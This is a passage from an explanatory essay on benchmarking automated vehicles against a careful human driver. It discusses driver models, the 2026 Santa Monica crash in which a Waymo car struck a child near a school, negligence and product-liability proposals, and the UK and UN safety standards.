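This limit on planning builds something like the sudden emergency doctrine into the benchmark. Software may be able to examine many more plans in the same time, so a vehicle that only matches ReD in such a conflict may be benefiting from an allowance it doesn't need.

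Waymo says ReD can also model a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. The model has some of the necessary parts, because it scores plans higher for safety margins and can also score them higher for providing a better view. But all three published comparisons with humans began with another vehicle's sudden move, and none involved a pedestrian. In the braking tests, the modelled driver's preferred speed was the speed at which the simulation started. To find out whether a careful driver would have slowed beside the parked cars, researchers would have to choose a careful driver's preferred speed and check the model against people who drive that way.

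### Typical drivers and careful ones

All four models remove lapses of attention, and all keep some human limits. They differ more in what an outsider can check.

| Model | Who built it | Lapses removed | Limits kept | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157, Model 1 | Background from Japan's carmakers' association | Inattention | Fixed delay of 1.15 seconds | Formulas and numbers, but the regulation gives no reasons for them |
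| Regulation 157, Model 2 | Researchers linked to the European Commission | Inattention | Delay of 0.75 seconds | Formulas and open code |
| NIEON | Waymo | Distraction, drowsiness and intoxication | Time needed to register surprise | Published papers on the method |
| ReD | Waymo and Delft | Distraction | Weak detection of slow changes, foot movement, few plans compared | Published method and research code |

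Waymo allows others to use ReD's research code for non-commercial purposes, including research and scientific publication. It's unclear whether this covers an expert paid by an injured pedestrian to test the company's claims. Besides the code, an outsider needs Waymo's driving software, or reliable records of what it did, to repeat the comparison between the model and the vehicle.

A driver model isn't necessarily careful just because it has no lapses. Waymo presents ReD as a careful and competent human driver, but Schumann and colleagues fitted it to typical drivers rather than especially careful ones. In one version of the junction test, about a tenth of the people crashed without any noticeable reaction, perhaps because they were distracted. The model leaves out that behaviour but otherwise mostly reproduces what attentive people do, including their mistakes.

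One of those mistakes is trusting other drivers too much. When Schumann and colleagues removed the model's assumption that others usually follow the rules, it reacted earlier at the junction and avoided nearly every crash. But it also became unreasonably cautious in ordinary traffic, where a driver can't brake for every car that might swerve. Some trust is necessary, and the law generally allows it until there is a reason for doubt. An automated vehicle that can measure whether an approaching car is slowing for a red light needs to rely less on trust than a person who glances at the car.

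### How preventable is preventable?

Regulation 157 sorts conflicts into preventable and unpreventable, but the same driver in the same conflict might crash one time and not the next. De Gelder and Op den Camp, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, propose using probabilities instead. They would simulate each conflict many times, with some randomness in the human response, and estimate how often a skilled and attentive driver avoids the collision.

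Engineers treat foreseeability in a similar way. They first measure how often a type of conflict occurs and how it varies, for example in speed and distance. They then choose the range of conditions a vehicle must handle, making it wide enough that the vehicle meets conditions outside it less often than a chosen rate. If a vehicle meets five cut-ins an hour and the chosen rate is once in 1,000 hours, the range has to include 99.98% of cut-ins. The most extreme cases matter most, but they are rare in any set of recordings, so the estimate is least certain for them.

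Someone must still choose the thresholds. A regulator might call a collision preventable only if a competent driver would avoid it more often than not, which resembles how civil courts decide whether carelessness caused an injury. Under that rule, a vehicle could crash every time in the conflict where ReD, the modelled driver, crashed in 82% of runs, and still pass. It would be better to require the vehicle to crash no more often than ReD does, which in this conflict means avoiding a crash in at least 18% of runs.

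## The Santa Monica school crash of January 2026

On 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries. Waymo then used a model of an attentive human driver to argue that a person would have hit her harder. Critics replied that a careful person would have been driving more slowly before she appeared.

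### What happened on 24th Street

The fullest public account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The vehicle had dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was empty when it turned left onto 24th Street at about 8:30 a.m. The weather was clear and the road was dry. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane.

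The girl got out of the fifth vehicle through the rear door on the side away from the Waymo, then hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its right headlight, and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb.

The crash happened in a 25-mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a 15-mph one. The NTSB later reported that the vehicle was travelling at 17 mph, 8 mph under the limit, when it hit the child. Some early commentary had suggested it was speeding. In FOX 2 Detroit's *Waymo vehicle hits child in Santa Monica*, a conference organiser pointed to a local 15-mph limit in school zones when children are present, and College Towns' *Waymo Hits a Kid Walking to School* (2026) placed that limit at the crash site itself. The NTSB hasn't published the vehicle's speed inside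 the 15-mph zone, but the vehicle could have obeyed that limit too, since gentle acceleration of 1 metre per second squared would have taken it from 15 to 17 mph in about 6 metres.

The change in speed limit does little to show whether the driving was careful enough. At 17 mph the vehicle covered those 40 feet in 1.6 seconds, and the street can hardly have become safer in that time.

Police told FOX 2 Detroit that the girl had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty. That might matter if she sued for damages, but drivers still owe reasonable care to people who cross in the wrong place, as children outside a school often do.

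### Waymo's comparison

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* says the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and cut the vehicle's speed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo called the difference "a demonstration of the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver", its name for the software.

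The difference between 6 and 14 mph would have mattered to the girl, because the energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed. A car carries more than five times as much energy at 14 mph as at 6 mph.

Waymo seems to have compared its software with a quick human driver, not a slow one chosen to make the software look good. If both brake at 7 metres per second squared, the two contact speeds imply that the human started braking only about 0.3 seconds after the software. If the software took 0.3 seconds to react, as in earlier examples, the human took 0.6 seconds, which is quick. A driver who needed a full second would have hit her at 17 mph, before the brakes came on.

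Many drivers would also have been going faster. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, who directs a University of San Francisco programme on automated vehicles, said that Waymos keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school zones, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed. On the same assumptions, an attentive human driving at a legal 25 mph would have hit her at 25 mph.

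The model was apparently NIEON, which gives the simulated human driver the same speed as the automated vehicle, so that driver was already passing the queue at 17 mph when the girl came out.

### Koopman's reply

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objected to that starting point. *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (Koopman, 2026) argues that the right comparison is with a careful and competent driver who adjusts to the risks already in view. He considers a young child coming out from among stopped cars an ordinary event: "it's called a Friday at school dropoff". He also objects to Waymo's statement that the girl entered the road "suddenly", since anyone coming out from behind an SUV would probably appear suddenly.

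In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, Koopman adds that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records. This is a good reason to doubt that reaction time is the main difference between careful and careless drivers. He also says that a careful driver would have slowed down earlier or taken a different route. The suggestion about the route is weaker, because the vehicle had just taken a passenger to the school, although Waymo could have chosen a drop-off point a few streets away.

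Negligence law supports the main part of his argument, because the allowance for sudden emergencies doesn't cover hazards a driver should have been ready for. The girl was probably hidden until the last moment, but the queue was visible earlier. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were also nearby, according to *ODI Resume* (2026), the document that opened the investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator.

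Koopman contrasts his careful driver with a robot that drives obliviously at the posted limit until a collision is imminent. He acknowledges that he didn't know whether the Waymo had adapted its driving. The NTSB later published figures showing that it wasn't driving at the limit. It may have been going 17 mph out of caution, or it may have still been accelerating after the turn. Waymo's records of the speed the software was planning to reach would show which explanation is correct.

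### How much slower would have been slow enough?

By a rough calculation from Waymo's figures, the car was going about 1 mph too fast to stop before it reached the girl. Braking at a constant rate over a fixed distance reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so that amount was 17² − 6², or 253. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that started at speed v would reach the girl at √(v² − 253), and would stop short of her if v were below √253, or about 15.9 mph.

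For the modelled human, the amount is 17² − 14², or 93, so that driver would have stopped before impact from any speed below √93, or about 9.6 mph.

Both results assume that the girl appears at the same distance ahead and that braking begins at the same point on the road. The second assumption underestimates how much room slower drivers have to brake, because they cover less ground while reacting. The size of the correction depends on the reaction times. If the software reacts in 0.3 seconds, the human reacts in 0.6 seconds and both brake at 7 metres per second squared, the girl appeared about 5.9 metres ahead. The software could then have stopped in time from about 16.2 mph and the human from about 13 mph.

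The table shows the speed at which each driver would have hit her.

| Approach speed | Waymo's software | Attentive human, braking from the same point | Attentive human, reacting in 0.6 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops short | 11 mph | 10 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops short | 9 mph | Under 1 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops short | 3 mph | Stops short |

Waymo's figures are also rounded. If each could be off by half a mile an hour, the 9.6 mph figure could be anything from about 8 to 11, while the 15.9 mph figure would change by only about half a mile an hour. The software might also have been able to stop from slightly above 15.9 mph, since Waymo gave the contact speed as "under 6 mph".

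A bigger difficulty is that a vehicle travelling at a different speed would have been somewhere else when the girl ran out. She came from the Waymo's left and was nearly past its right headlight when it hit her, so if it had arrived a fraction of a second later, it might have missed her without stopping. A much faster vehicle might have passed the gap before she reached it. The calculation therefore can't show what would have happened that morning if the vehicle had driven more slowly along the whole street. It does show which approach speeds leave room to stop when a child appears about 6 metres ahead, which is more useful to a designer, who can't control when a child runs out.

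### When should the comparison begin?

If the comparison begins when the girl appears, Waymo's software did better than the attentive human, because it hit her at less than half the speed.

If the comparison begins a few seconds earlier, when the vehicle turned onto 24th Street, the result depends on how fast a careful driver would have gone. A human approaching a little slower than the Waymo, at 15 mph, would still have hit her harder than the Waymo did, at 10 or 11 mph. To do better than the Waymo, a human would have had to approach at less than about 14 mph if we allow for the shorter reaction distance, or about 11 mph if we don't. Koopman's argument therefore works only if a careful driver would have driven quite slowly, and he doesn't give a speed.

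College Towns, a newsletter on urban planning, describes a visit to the school after the crash. Its writer thought that cars should creep past at the start and end of the school day, and that the vehicle's quick reactions had let it go slightly faster than a reasonable human would. But he visited on a Saturday, when there was no line of stopped cars at drop-off, so this is an opinion about careful driving rather than a measurement of it. Researchers could record speeds on 24th Street on school mornings, but they would still have to decide which drivers were careful.

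Waymo could also rerun the crash with ReD, its newer driver model, and start the simulation at the turn. Engineers would still have to choose the modelled driver's preferred speed.

The vehicle can also be compared with the same vehicle driven more cautiously. A court that applied the superior-skill rule to software would focus less on how hard a human would have hit the girl than on whether the vehicle, with its own reactions, should have been going slower. From 15 mph, the limit that applied 12 metres earlier, the vehicle would have stopped before hitting her. Slowing from 17 to 15 mph adds less than two seconds over 100 metres, and the vehicle had no passenger to delay.

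So the Waymo may have done better than a fairly careful human and still have driven carelessly for a machine with its abilities. This is the most serious problem with the company's comparison, because the quick reactions that made the software look good would also have made a small reduction in speed so effective.

It would be unfair to treat 15.9 mph as the speed Waymo should have known to stay under, because nobody could have calculated that number before the crash. If the girl had come out 4 metres ahead of the car, a Waymo doing 15 mph would have hit her at about 9 mph, and critics would now be asking why it wasn't doing 10 mph. A company has to choose a speed that accounts for all the distances at which children might appear, using its records of how often they do. Waymo hasn't published the reasoning behind its speed on this street.

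### What the investigators are asking

NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. It is examining whether the Waymo "exercised appropriate caution" given that it was close to the school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians nearby. This is almost the question a court would ask in a negligence case, and it covers the driving before the girl appeared. The agency also expects to examine how the software is meant to behave in school zones "and neighboring areas", which would include a spot 40 feet past a change in the speed limit.

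NHTSA later sent Waymo more detailed questions, which appear in the company's reply, although every answer is blank in the public copy. The agency asked how Waymo maps school zones and determines their speed limits, how its vehicles recognise children and groups of children, and how many times each vehicle has driven through a school zone. The number of times is relevant to what the company could have foreseen.

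NHTSA also asked for video starting 30 seconds before contact, the software's planned paths, and the vehicle's speed. Under the reaction times assumed above, the girl was in view for about one second before the vehicle hit her. Nearly all the requested video would therefore show how the vehicle approached the queue, a period that Waymo's comparison leaves out. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should share its video with the public, including what the child was doing before she emerged. The NTSB already has footage from the vehicle and a school security camera.

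As of early December 2026, neither agency appears to have published a conclusion, and the NTSB hasn't announced a probable cause. In November, Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) mentioned the Santa Monica investigation but reported no outcome.

That article was about a separate NHTSA inquiry into Waymos that drove past school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. In one, a vehicle stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. The bus cases are poor evidence about the Santa Monica vehicle's speed on 24th Street, because passing a stopped bus breaks an explicit rule and that vehicle may have broken none. They are, however, evidence against relying on software updates to correct such behaviour quickly. Riggs had told KQED in January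 that Waymo can issue a fix to its whole fleet, which then shouldn't repeat the mistake. By November, according to NHTSA, most of the school-bus incidents had happened after Waymo said its fix was in every affected vehicle.

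## How liability proposals and regulators use the standard

Negligence law judges how people drive, but a driverless car has no human driver. Someone injured by one can argue that the car was a defective product, or a legislature can change the law so that courts treat the software as a driver. Regulators must also decide how well software has to drive before it can carry the public. British, European Union and UN rule-makers have all chosen some version of the reasonable-driver standard.

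### The computer driver

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, who criticised Waymo's account of the Santa Monica crash, propose a new legal category, the "computer driver", in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023). The manufacturer would be liable if a computer driver's negligence injured somebody.

*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (Widen and Koopman, 2024) contains a draft statute under which a computer driver is negligent if a court or jury finds that it took less care than an attentive and unimpaired human driver would have taken in similar circumstances.

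Suppose a driverless car runs a red light and hits a pedestrian on a crossing. Her lawyer has to show that the light was red, that the car went through it and that the impact injured her. In most American states that would normally be enough because running the light breaks a safety statute, so the lawyer would not have to explain to the jury why the software missed the signal.

The usual rules on shared fault would still apply, so the manufacturer could ask for lower damages if the pedestrian had been careless too. For vehicles that hand control back to a person, the statute would set a period after the handover during which that person can't share the blame. If the period were ten seconds and the car crashed after four, the manufacturer couldn't argue that the person should have reacted faster.

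In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine a worse version of the red-light case. The manufacturer has fitted a reclining seat and invited the car's user to take a nap. The car kills a pedestrian while the user is asleep, and the police arrest him. It would be unfair to convict him for doing what the manufacturer said he could do. Koopman and Widen would hold the manufacturer responsible.

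The proposal would also preserve the American division of labour in which the federal government regulates vehicle equipment and the states regulate drivers and driving. Widen and Koopman want to prevent decisions about who pays for a crash from moving from the states to the federal government, which could happen if software counted only as equipment.

The reasonable-driver standard doesn't excuse human lapses, but it does allow for human limits, so a vehicle that waits 1.2 seconds to react when it could react in 0.3 might still meet it. Product liability handles such a case better.

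### Proving that a design was defective

In an American design-defect claim, the injured person usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have made the product safer. For the vehicle that waits 1.2 seconds, the alternative is easy to identify, because the same vehicle with a shorter delay would have stopped. The manufacturer would then have to explain why it chose the longer delay.

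The red-light case is much harder to bring this way. The pedestrian's lawyer needs engineers to find out why the software missed the signal, propose a camera or a training method that would have detected it, and show that the change was affordable. If the pedestrian's medical bills and lost wages come to $15,000 and the engineers charge $100,000, she can't afford to sue.

Germany's Ethics Commission wanted product liability to govern crashes involving automated vehicles. Koopman and Widen would keep product liability but add a negligence claim, which they consider cheaper and more efficient for ordinary crashes. Having both claims seems better than having either alone, because a victim could claim negligence when the vehicle drove worse than a person should, and a defective design when it drove like a person but could easily have done better. Abbott would replace strict liability with negligence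 once a machine proved safer than people.

In 2024 Koopman and Widen called the law on negligent computer driving unsettled. In an early American case, Oscar Nilsson, a San Francisco motorcyclist, sued General Motors in 2018 after a collision with one of its self-driving test cars, which had a backup driver on board. He claimed that the car itself had driven negligently. General Motors accepted that the car had to use reasonable care, but the two sides settled before any court ruled on the point.

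Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate people injured in a crash that an insured automated vehicle causes while driving itself. Those injured don't have to prove negligence or a defect. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer, so disputes about the software can be left to companies with their own experts. But the Act gives programmers little guidance, because the insurer pays whether the vehicle drove well or badly.

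### Three standards for Britain

Guidance for programmers has to come from a different law, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. It allows the transport secretary to authorise a vehicle that can drive itself "safely and legally". The secretary must consider a statement of safety principles when deciding what counts as safe. The UK government published a draft of that statement on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026).

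The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, had offered three possible standards before the Act. An automated vehicle could be:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer overall than the average human driver

Only the first standard directly concerns how well the vehicle drives. The second depends on who was to blame, so software that never caused a crash but often failed to avoid other people's mistakes might pass. The third is the easiest to meet because the average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A company could also meet it with a vehicle that drove very well on motorways and badly near schools.

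Everyone who answered the commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. In their 2022 report, the commissions recommended requiring the transport secretary to publish a standard. Parliament settled part of the question in the Act, which says the principles must aim for safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent human drivers, and for better road safety than Britain would otherwise have.

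"Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers in Britain, as the UK government's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) explains. A motorist who falls below it commits the offence of careless driving.

### Why not higher?

The Act allowed the government to set a higher standard than that of a careful and competent human driver, but the draft sets one "equivalent to" it.

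Officials argue that the lower option is already demanding, because a careful and competent driver is better than an average one. People in six public workshops accepted the benchmark more readily once they understood this. But this argument doesn't justify setting the standard for machines no higher than what a good human driver can do.

The government also found no definition of a higher standard. Respondents to its 2025 call for evidence suggested earlier detection of hazards and better responses to the unexpected, but many of their suggestions also appeared in descriptions of careful and competent driving. The lack of a definition is a weak reason to prefer the lower standard, since officials admit that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged either. The government could make a higher standard specific by requiring a vehicle to start braking as soon as its own sensors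 and software reasonably allow, which testers could measure more easily than competence.

The best reason is that a higher British standard would add requirements beyond the international ones, which the government expects would slow authorisation. If automated vehicles prevent deaths, each year of delay would mean more deaths. But the government doesn't estimate how long the delay would be, and its own evidence suggests that a leading company might not need much extra time. The consultation cites research by Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with ordinary drivers over 56.7 million miles. This doesn't prove that Waymo's cars would pass a test based on careful drivers, but it makes a slightly higher standard look achievable.

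When an earlier government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. According to the UK Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which covers the 80 responses to the 2025 call for evidence, several respondents pointed out that the public expects much more of railways and airlines than of human drivers. Some wanted officials to check first whether a company had followed good engineering practice, and to compare its vehicles with human drivers later, when there was enough data.

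### Behaviours instead of a target

Some respondents wanted the government to set a numerical safety target, for example that automated vehicles have 50% fewer collisions than human drivers or match the safest 10% of human drivers. The government rejected numerical targets mainly because no company could show in time that it had met one.

The arithmetic supports the government's position. Koopman and Widen cite a British rate of one death per 192 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its vehicles had a lower rate, a company would need about 575 million miles without a death. A pilot fleet of 100 vehicles, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would take 115 years. Injuries are more common, so a comparison based on them would take less time, but police records of injuries are unreliable in some regions. Both kinds of data also become available only after the vehicles are on the road.

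The draft therefore lists ten principles, most of which describe how a vehicle should behave. It should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, keep control, predict and respond to hazards, adapt to the road and weather, and take particular care around children and other people at risk. An examiner can look for these things on a test drive. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has already helped adapt its examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering something similar for lane-keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

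A definition of that kind avoids the problem of the average driver. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a way to turn examiners' judgement into numbers. Expert assessors record their opinions while someone drives, and engineers use formulas to describe relationships between road users, such as the gap to the car in front. A driver counts as competent while these values stay within acceptable ranges. The method would need many more drives to cover every situation and Europe's different driving cultures.

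Even if each automated vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet may not be as safe as one, although the government believes it will be. Suppose a vision system fails to notice one pedestrian in every 100,000. On a test drive past 1,000 pedestrians, it has a 99% chance of making no mistake. But a thousand such vehicles, each passing 500 pedestrians a day, will miss an average of five people a day. Examiners can assume that a learner who sees pedestrians reliably for 40 minutes has normal eyesight, but they know much less about how software fails. The simulations, the company's own safety evidence and the annual fleet report that the Act requires therefore matter more than the test drive.

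The tenth principle is the most precise about the human benchmark. A company that compares its vehicle with human drivers should use British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow traffic rules. This excludes lapses and unlawful habits but keeps human limits and any habit that breaks no rule, such as driving past a row of parked cars at a full 30 mph. The third principle, which requires vehicles to predict hazards, should exclude that habit, but it doesn't specify a speed.

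If the Santa Monica crash had happened in Britain, the vehicle would have satisfied the first principle by staying under the speed limit. Whether 17 mph was slow enough beside a school queue would depend on the third principle, on hazards, and the seventh, on vulnerable people. Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, told Parliament that the transport secretary may use the principles when considering investigations and sanctions. Officials would then have to judge the speed themselves, much as a court would.

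### Reducing harm for everybody

The sixth draft principle comes closest to the choice between braking and swerving. Under it, self-driving vehicles should:

- seek to minimise risk to their occupants and to other road users
- avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users"
- seek to minimise the potential for harm when safety risks occur

A vehicle often can't minimise risk to its occupants and to everyone else at once. In the earlier example of the distant oncoming car, braking leaves the pedestrian in danger, while swerving exposes the passenger and the oncoming driver to a much smaller risk. The principle doesn't rank the passenger above or below the pedestrian. "Potential for harm" is also ambiguous. If it means expected harm, the vehicle should swerve, but if it means the worst possible outcome, the vehicle should brake.

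Koopman and Widen suggest a more definite rule, at least until people agree on a better one. Once the software calculates that the vehicle is reasonably likely to hurt someone, the vehicle may try to reduce that harm but mustn't harm anyone who wasn't already in danger. A vehicle heading for a tree couldn't swerve into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. The British principle, read literally, might require that swerve, because injuring one person does less harm than injuring several. The government may well not have intended this, but the draft, like German law, doesn't address the number of people at risk.

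The draft principle's wording on groups of road users also needs tightening. In its explanation, the government writes that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group, but the principle prohibits only a "disproportionate" increase in risk. Suppose automated vehicles halve injuries to people in cars but raise injuries to cyclists by 5%. That outcome conflicts with the explanation, yet a company could argue that the increase is proportionate to the benefit. A European Commission report on ethics, which Koopman and Widen cite, is clearer because it recommends that no category of road user should face more risk of harm than before.

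The rule is also difficult to check. An examiner riding in a vehicle can see whether it gives a cyclist enough room, but not whether cyclists as a group are becoming less safe. Measuring that requires the kind of injury data that the government considers too scarce for a numerical target. For smaller groups, such as wheelchair users, there may never be enough data, so companies would have to deliberately test how their vehicles behave around them. No disability organisation was among the 80 respondents to the 2025 call for evidence, although the draft names disabled people as needing particular care.

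The consultation was due to run until September 2026. ITS UK, an industry body, supported the draft as a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). As of early December, the government doesn't appear to have published its response. It plans to put a final statement before Parliament in 2027, so the wording of the sixth principle could still change.

### The UN regulation

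The international rules that Britain wants to match are nearly in force. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The forum adopted two regulations because countries that approve vehicles before sale work under a different treaty from countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

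The United Nations (2026) notified the first group of countries of the draft regulation on 30 July. Under the treaty procedure, the regulation will count as adopted after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of those countries object. UN News had expected the rules to take effect sooner, in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026).

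Under the regulation, an automated driving system must pose no unreasonable risk and be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers need an audited system for managing safety, credible tests, a recorder for safety data, and continuous monitoring of their vehicles on the road, which together cover much that a driving test would miss.

The new regulation leaves the careful driver largely undefined, whereas the annex to Regulation 157 contains formulas for two modelled drivers. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the phrase as a "general concept". Manufacturers would explain how they interpret it and allow for differences between countries. They could use a model of a driver, a list of behaviours or both, and the guidance doesn't rank one approach above the others.

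Some flexibility makes sense after the problems with the Regulation 157 models, one of which crashed where ordinary drivers hadn't. But this flexibility lets each company choose the driver model its vehicle is compared with. A company could choose a model that starts each test at the vehicle's own speed, as Waymo's NIEON does, without showing that a careful person would have been driving that fast. The approval authority would have to notice the omission and ask for separate evidence about speed.

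American law leaves less room for a general concept such as the reasonable driver. Federal vehicle standards must be objective, which in practice means an independent tester can repeat the test and get the same result. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) confirms that the agency has begun work on performance requirements for automated driving, which it also calls National Competency Standards. An objective standard might require a vehicle travelling at 25 mph to stop for a dummy that appears 13 metres ahead. A manufacturer would know exactly what to build, but a vehicle could pass every such test and still approach a school too fast.

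### A good average and a negligent act

The strongest evidence that automated vehicles are safe comes from fleet-wide records. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). At the American rate that Koopman and Widen cite, about one death per 74 million miles, human drivers would have been involved in only three or four deaths over that distance, so the injury figures are much more reliable than any figure on deaths could be.

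An 82% reduction means 18 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 100. It doesn't measure how the car drove in any of the 18. Somebody may have run into a stationary Waymo in one crash, and the Waymo may have done something no careful driver would do in another. The same fleet includes the cars that drove past stopped school buses in Austin.

A court deciding a negligence claim considers only the crash at issue. Koopman and Widen write that a person who saves a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". A driver with a perfect 40-year record is still guilty if he runs a red light drunk and causes a crash, although his record may reduce the penalty. Koopman and Widen would apply the same rule to software, and they are right to, because a pedestrian hit by an automated car had her own claim to reasonable care, which the car's safe driving around other people doesn't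 satisfy.

A fleet that is safer than human drivers already owes less in damages because it has fewer crashes to pay for. Suppose half of all injury crashes are the driver's fault and each of those costs $200,000. Human drivers with 100 injury crashes would owe $10 million, while a fleet with 18 would owe $1.8 million. Companies might object that holding the fleet liable for its nine negligent crashes punishes a technology that saves lives. But excusing those crashes would reward the fleet a second time for its safety record, at the expense of the people it injured.

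The average is more useful for other decisions, such as whether to let a company add 1,000 vehicles. A regulator making that decision should care a great deal about how many injuries the vehicles will cause or prevent, but when investigating a single crash, it should look at what the vehicle did.

### Several tests at once

Koopman and Widen conclude that an automated vehicle should pass several tests, and that good results on one wouldn't make up for failing another. The vehicle should cause less harm than human drivers in comparable conditions, shift no risk onto vulnerable people, avoid negligent driving, follow the industry's own safety standards, meet regulators' requirements for particular features, and satisfy concerns about ethics and fairness.

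They illustrate the need for this with two invented fleets. One halves total deaths, but everyone it harms is a child getting on or off a school bus. The other cuts pedestrian deaths by 90%, but its vehicles cause all the remaining ones by rolling through stop signs. Both fleets have excellent averages, and judging them by those averages gives the company no particular reason to fix the fault, though it probably could.

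The comparison with human drivers is easy to get wrong. A new robotaxi on dry city streets will look safe beside the average American car, which is 12 years old and is sometimes driven in snow or by someone drunk. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. Newer equipment can also make up for worse software. If automatic emergency braking makes a car 20% safer and the automated driving system then makes it 10% more dangerous, the car is still safer than older cars without automatic braking, but less safe than the same car driven by a person.

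Averages that count only the crashes a vehicle caused are even worse. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet whose vehicles are rear-ended twice as often as human-driven cars, perhaps because they brake for no visible reason. The driver behind is blamed every time, so none of these crashes count against the fleet. They also cite a real crash from 2022, in which a robotaxi turned left at night across the path of a speeding car because it had predicted that the car would slow down and turn. When the car came straight on, the robotaxi stopped in front of it. The speeding driver was more at fault, but the robotaxi could have waited. Koopman and Widen want companies to show that their vehicles both cause fewer crashes and are involved in fewer crashes than human drivers.

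The public may already judge companies this way. In experiments on crashes that were another driver's fault, De Freitas and colleagues found that people held the maker of an automated vehicle more liable than a human driver in the same position. Participants seemed to find it easier to imagine what the automated vehicle could have done to avoid the crash. This could be unfair to companies whose vehicles could not have avoided it. But where the vehicle could have, the participants' judgments were close to the superior-skill rule.

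A past average may also be a poor predictor of future performance. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, whereas a bad software update can affect every vehicle in a fleet on the same day. Koopman and Widen give this as one reason for requiring companies to follow engineering standards, which can catch some faults before they cause a crash.

They accept that requiring all these tests at once may reduce the total benefit, because it limits the transfer of risk. They quote Goodall's example of a vehicle that saves 1,000 car occupants but kills 100 more pedestrians. Keeping it off the road would mean 900 more deaths, and a regulator should hesitate to accept so many for the sake of a rule about groups. Usually it won't have to choose between the whole fleet and nothing. It can order the company to repair one function, as happened with Tesla's rolling stop, or keep the vehicles away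 from schools at drop-off time until they handle children properly.
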